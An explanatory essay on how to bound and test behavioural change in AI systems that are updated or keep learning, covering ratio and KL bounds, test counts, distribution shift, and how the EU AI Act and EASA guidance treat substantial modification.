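A system can behave differently even if every hash of its weights matches. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) lists other changes that can affect a system's risks, including new tools and data sources, revised system prompts (standing instructions to the model), and different filter settings. In one of his examples, a company uses a vendor's AI system to screen job applicants. The personnel department changes how the system weighs candidates' scores and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist. The code and training data stay the same, but the system now selects different people.

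Another of Schnurr's examples involves several linked systems in a hospital. One estimates each patient's surgical risk, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's provider retrains it on newer data, following a plan declared in advance, and its accuracy for elderly patients improves. The ward system is unchanged, but it now receives scores that may fall outside the range its provider validated it for, and it may perform worse.

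A developer can guard against some of these changes by hashing everything that shapes the system's behavior, including prompts, adapters, tool versions, filter settings and a snapshot of the memory. This works only for files the developer controls. Web pages change without notice, and another company's model that the system calls as a tool may too. For these, the safety case has to rely on limits on what the system can do regardless of what it reads, such as file permissions.

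### How many tests a bound can save

Suppose a developer wants to show that a model gives harmful replies to fewer than one request in 100,000. If *n* independent tests produce no harmful reply, the developer can rule out a harm rate of *h* or more at 95% confidence when

(1 − *h*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For *h* = 0.00001, this takes about 300,000 tests. Composer would go through 1,750 checkpoints in a year, so testing every one would take 525 million tests. Computers could run 300,000 tests in five hours, at about 17 per second, but judging the replies is harder. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 would raise about 300 false alarms per checkpoint that people would have to review.

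Now suppose the developer tests only the reference model and proves a ratio bound of 0.1 nats, so that no reply to any request can become more than 1.105 times as likely. Every later version within the bound then has a harm rate below 1.105 in 100,000 on the same mix of requests, with no further tests. To keep the limit at exactly one in 100,000, the developer can test the reference model more thoroughly at the start:

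tests needed ≈ 3 × (largest ratio) / *h*

With a largest ratio of 1.105, this comes to about 330,000 tests. Even if replies could become twice as likely, 600,000 tests would be enough. The developer needs to run these tests only once, as long as the bound always limits change relative to the tested model.

A KL bound of 0.1 nats is too loose to help here, because it would allow the harm rate to rise from one in 100,000 to about 1.6%. To conclude from this bound that the updated model's rate is below one in 100,000, the developer would have to show that the reference model's rate was below one in 10⁴³⁰⁰, which no amount of testing could do.

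### Why the ratio bound is hard to prove

A developer can calculate the ratio for any one reply by running both models on it. But the bound has to cover every possible reply to every request, and the largest ratio may occur on a reply so rare that it never appears in testing.

A proof could bound how far each logit moves. If no logit moves by more than *c*, no token becomes more than *e*^(2*c*) times as likely, and no reply of *T* tokens becomes more than *e*^(2*cT*) times as likely. For this to guarantee that no 1,000-token reply becomes more than 1.105 times as likely, *c* can be at most 0.00005. Provable bounds for deep networks are usually far too loose to establish this.

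A ratio bound is easier to enforce while the model writes. A program can run both models and cap each token's probability at a fixed multiple of its probability under the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, the adapted model gives them 30% and 70%, and the multiple is 1.1. The program then gives the second token 44% and the first the remaining 56%. The cap holds whatever the adapted weights are. But the multiples compound, so the program also needs a limit on their product over the whole reply. If that limit is 1.105, choosing the second token uses almost all of it, and the program then has to follow the reference model closely. The method also requires running two models at once and leaves the adapted model little room to use what it has learned.

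### When the inputs change

With a proved ratio bound, earlier test results apply to an updated model only if the mix of requests stays the same. If a coding model is unusually prone to mistakes in database migrations, a new customer who requests many migrations raises the harm rate even without a model update.

If monitoring shows that no kind of request has become more than twice as common as in the tests, the change in the mix of requests can at most double the harm rate, so the developer can multiply the ratio bound by two to account for it. The calculation fails if the model receives kinds of requests that the tests left out.

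An agent's actions also change what it sees next. Within a single task, a ratio bound can allow for this. The probability of a whole sequence of actions and results is

(product of the agent's probabilities for its actions) × (product of the environment's probabilities for its responses)

If the environment responds to the same actions in the same way, the second factor is the same for the old and new agents, so it cancels when the developer compares them. A bound on the first factor over the whole task therefore limits how much more likely any sequence can become, including one that leads to unfamiliar situations. The calculation no longer works if months of earlier edits have altered the codebase, or if programmers have stopped checking the agent's work. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists such feedback loops among the causes of distribution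 shift, a mismatch between a model's training data and the data it later receives.

### European rules on systems that keep learning

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. They must also mitigate any feedback loops that remain. High-risk systems include certain systems used in hiring, education and critical infrastructure. Article 15 separately calls for measures against data poisoning where appropriate. It sets no numerical limit on how much a system may change.

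As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. They start on December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. Lawmakers postponed the duties partly because technical standards were late. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the harmonized standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

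A high-risk learning system needs a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines this as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, changes from continued learning are exempt if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them during the original conformity assessment. Schnurr adds that they must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. A developer with a reliable bound on learning would therefore have a strong case for the exemption.

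Pacchiardi and colleagues suggested bounding in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behavior, but they knew of no technique that could do this and doubted that one would appear soon. Certified regions now come close for small networks and linear classifiers. A company that ranks job applicants with a linear classifier could in principle include its certified box in the original assessment. Nobody has shown that the method works for a whole language model.

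General-purpose assistants fit these rules poorly. Schnurr notes that they usually have no original conformity assessment as a baseline, because they aren't high-risk until someone adapts them to a high-risk purpose. Composer probably falls outside the rules for the same reason. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

Aviation guidance puts more emphasis on knowing which version is in use. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), lists configuration control among the evidence it expects in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, and warns that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates. It also suggests that authorities ask how an operator will detect worsening performance and shifts in the data after deployment. The paper gives no separate rules for models that keep learning in service. In June 2026, EASA published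 a draft that extends its more detailed guidance to reinforcement learning. This doesn't by itself cover online learning, since a manufacturer can train a controller by reinforcement and freeze it before the first flight.
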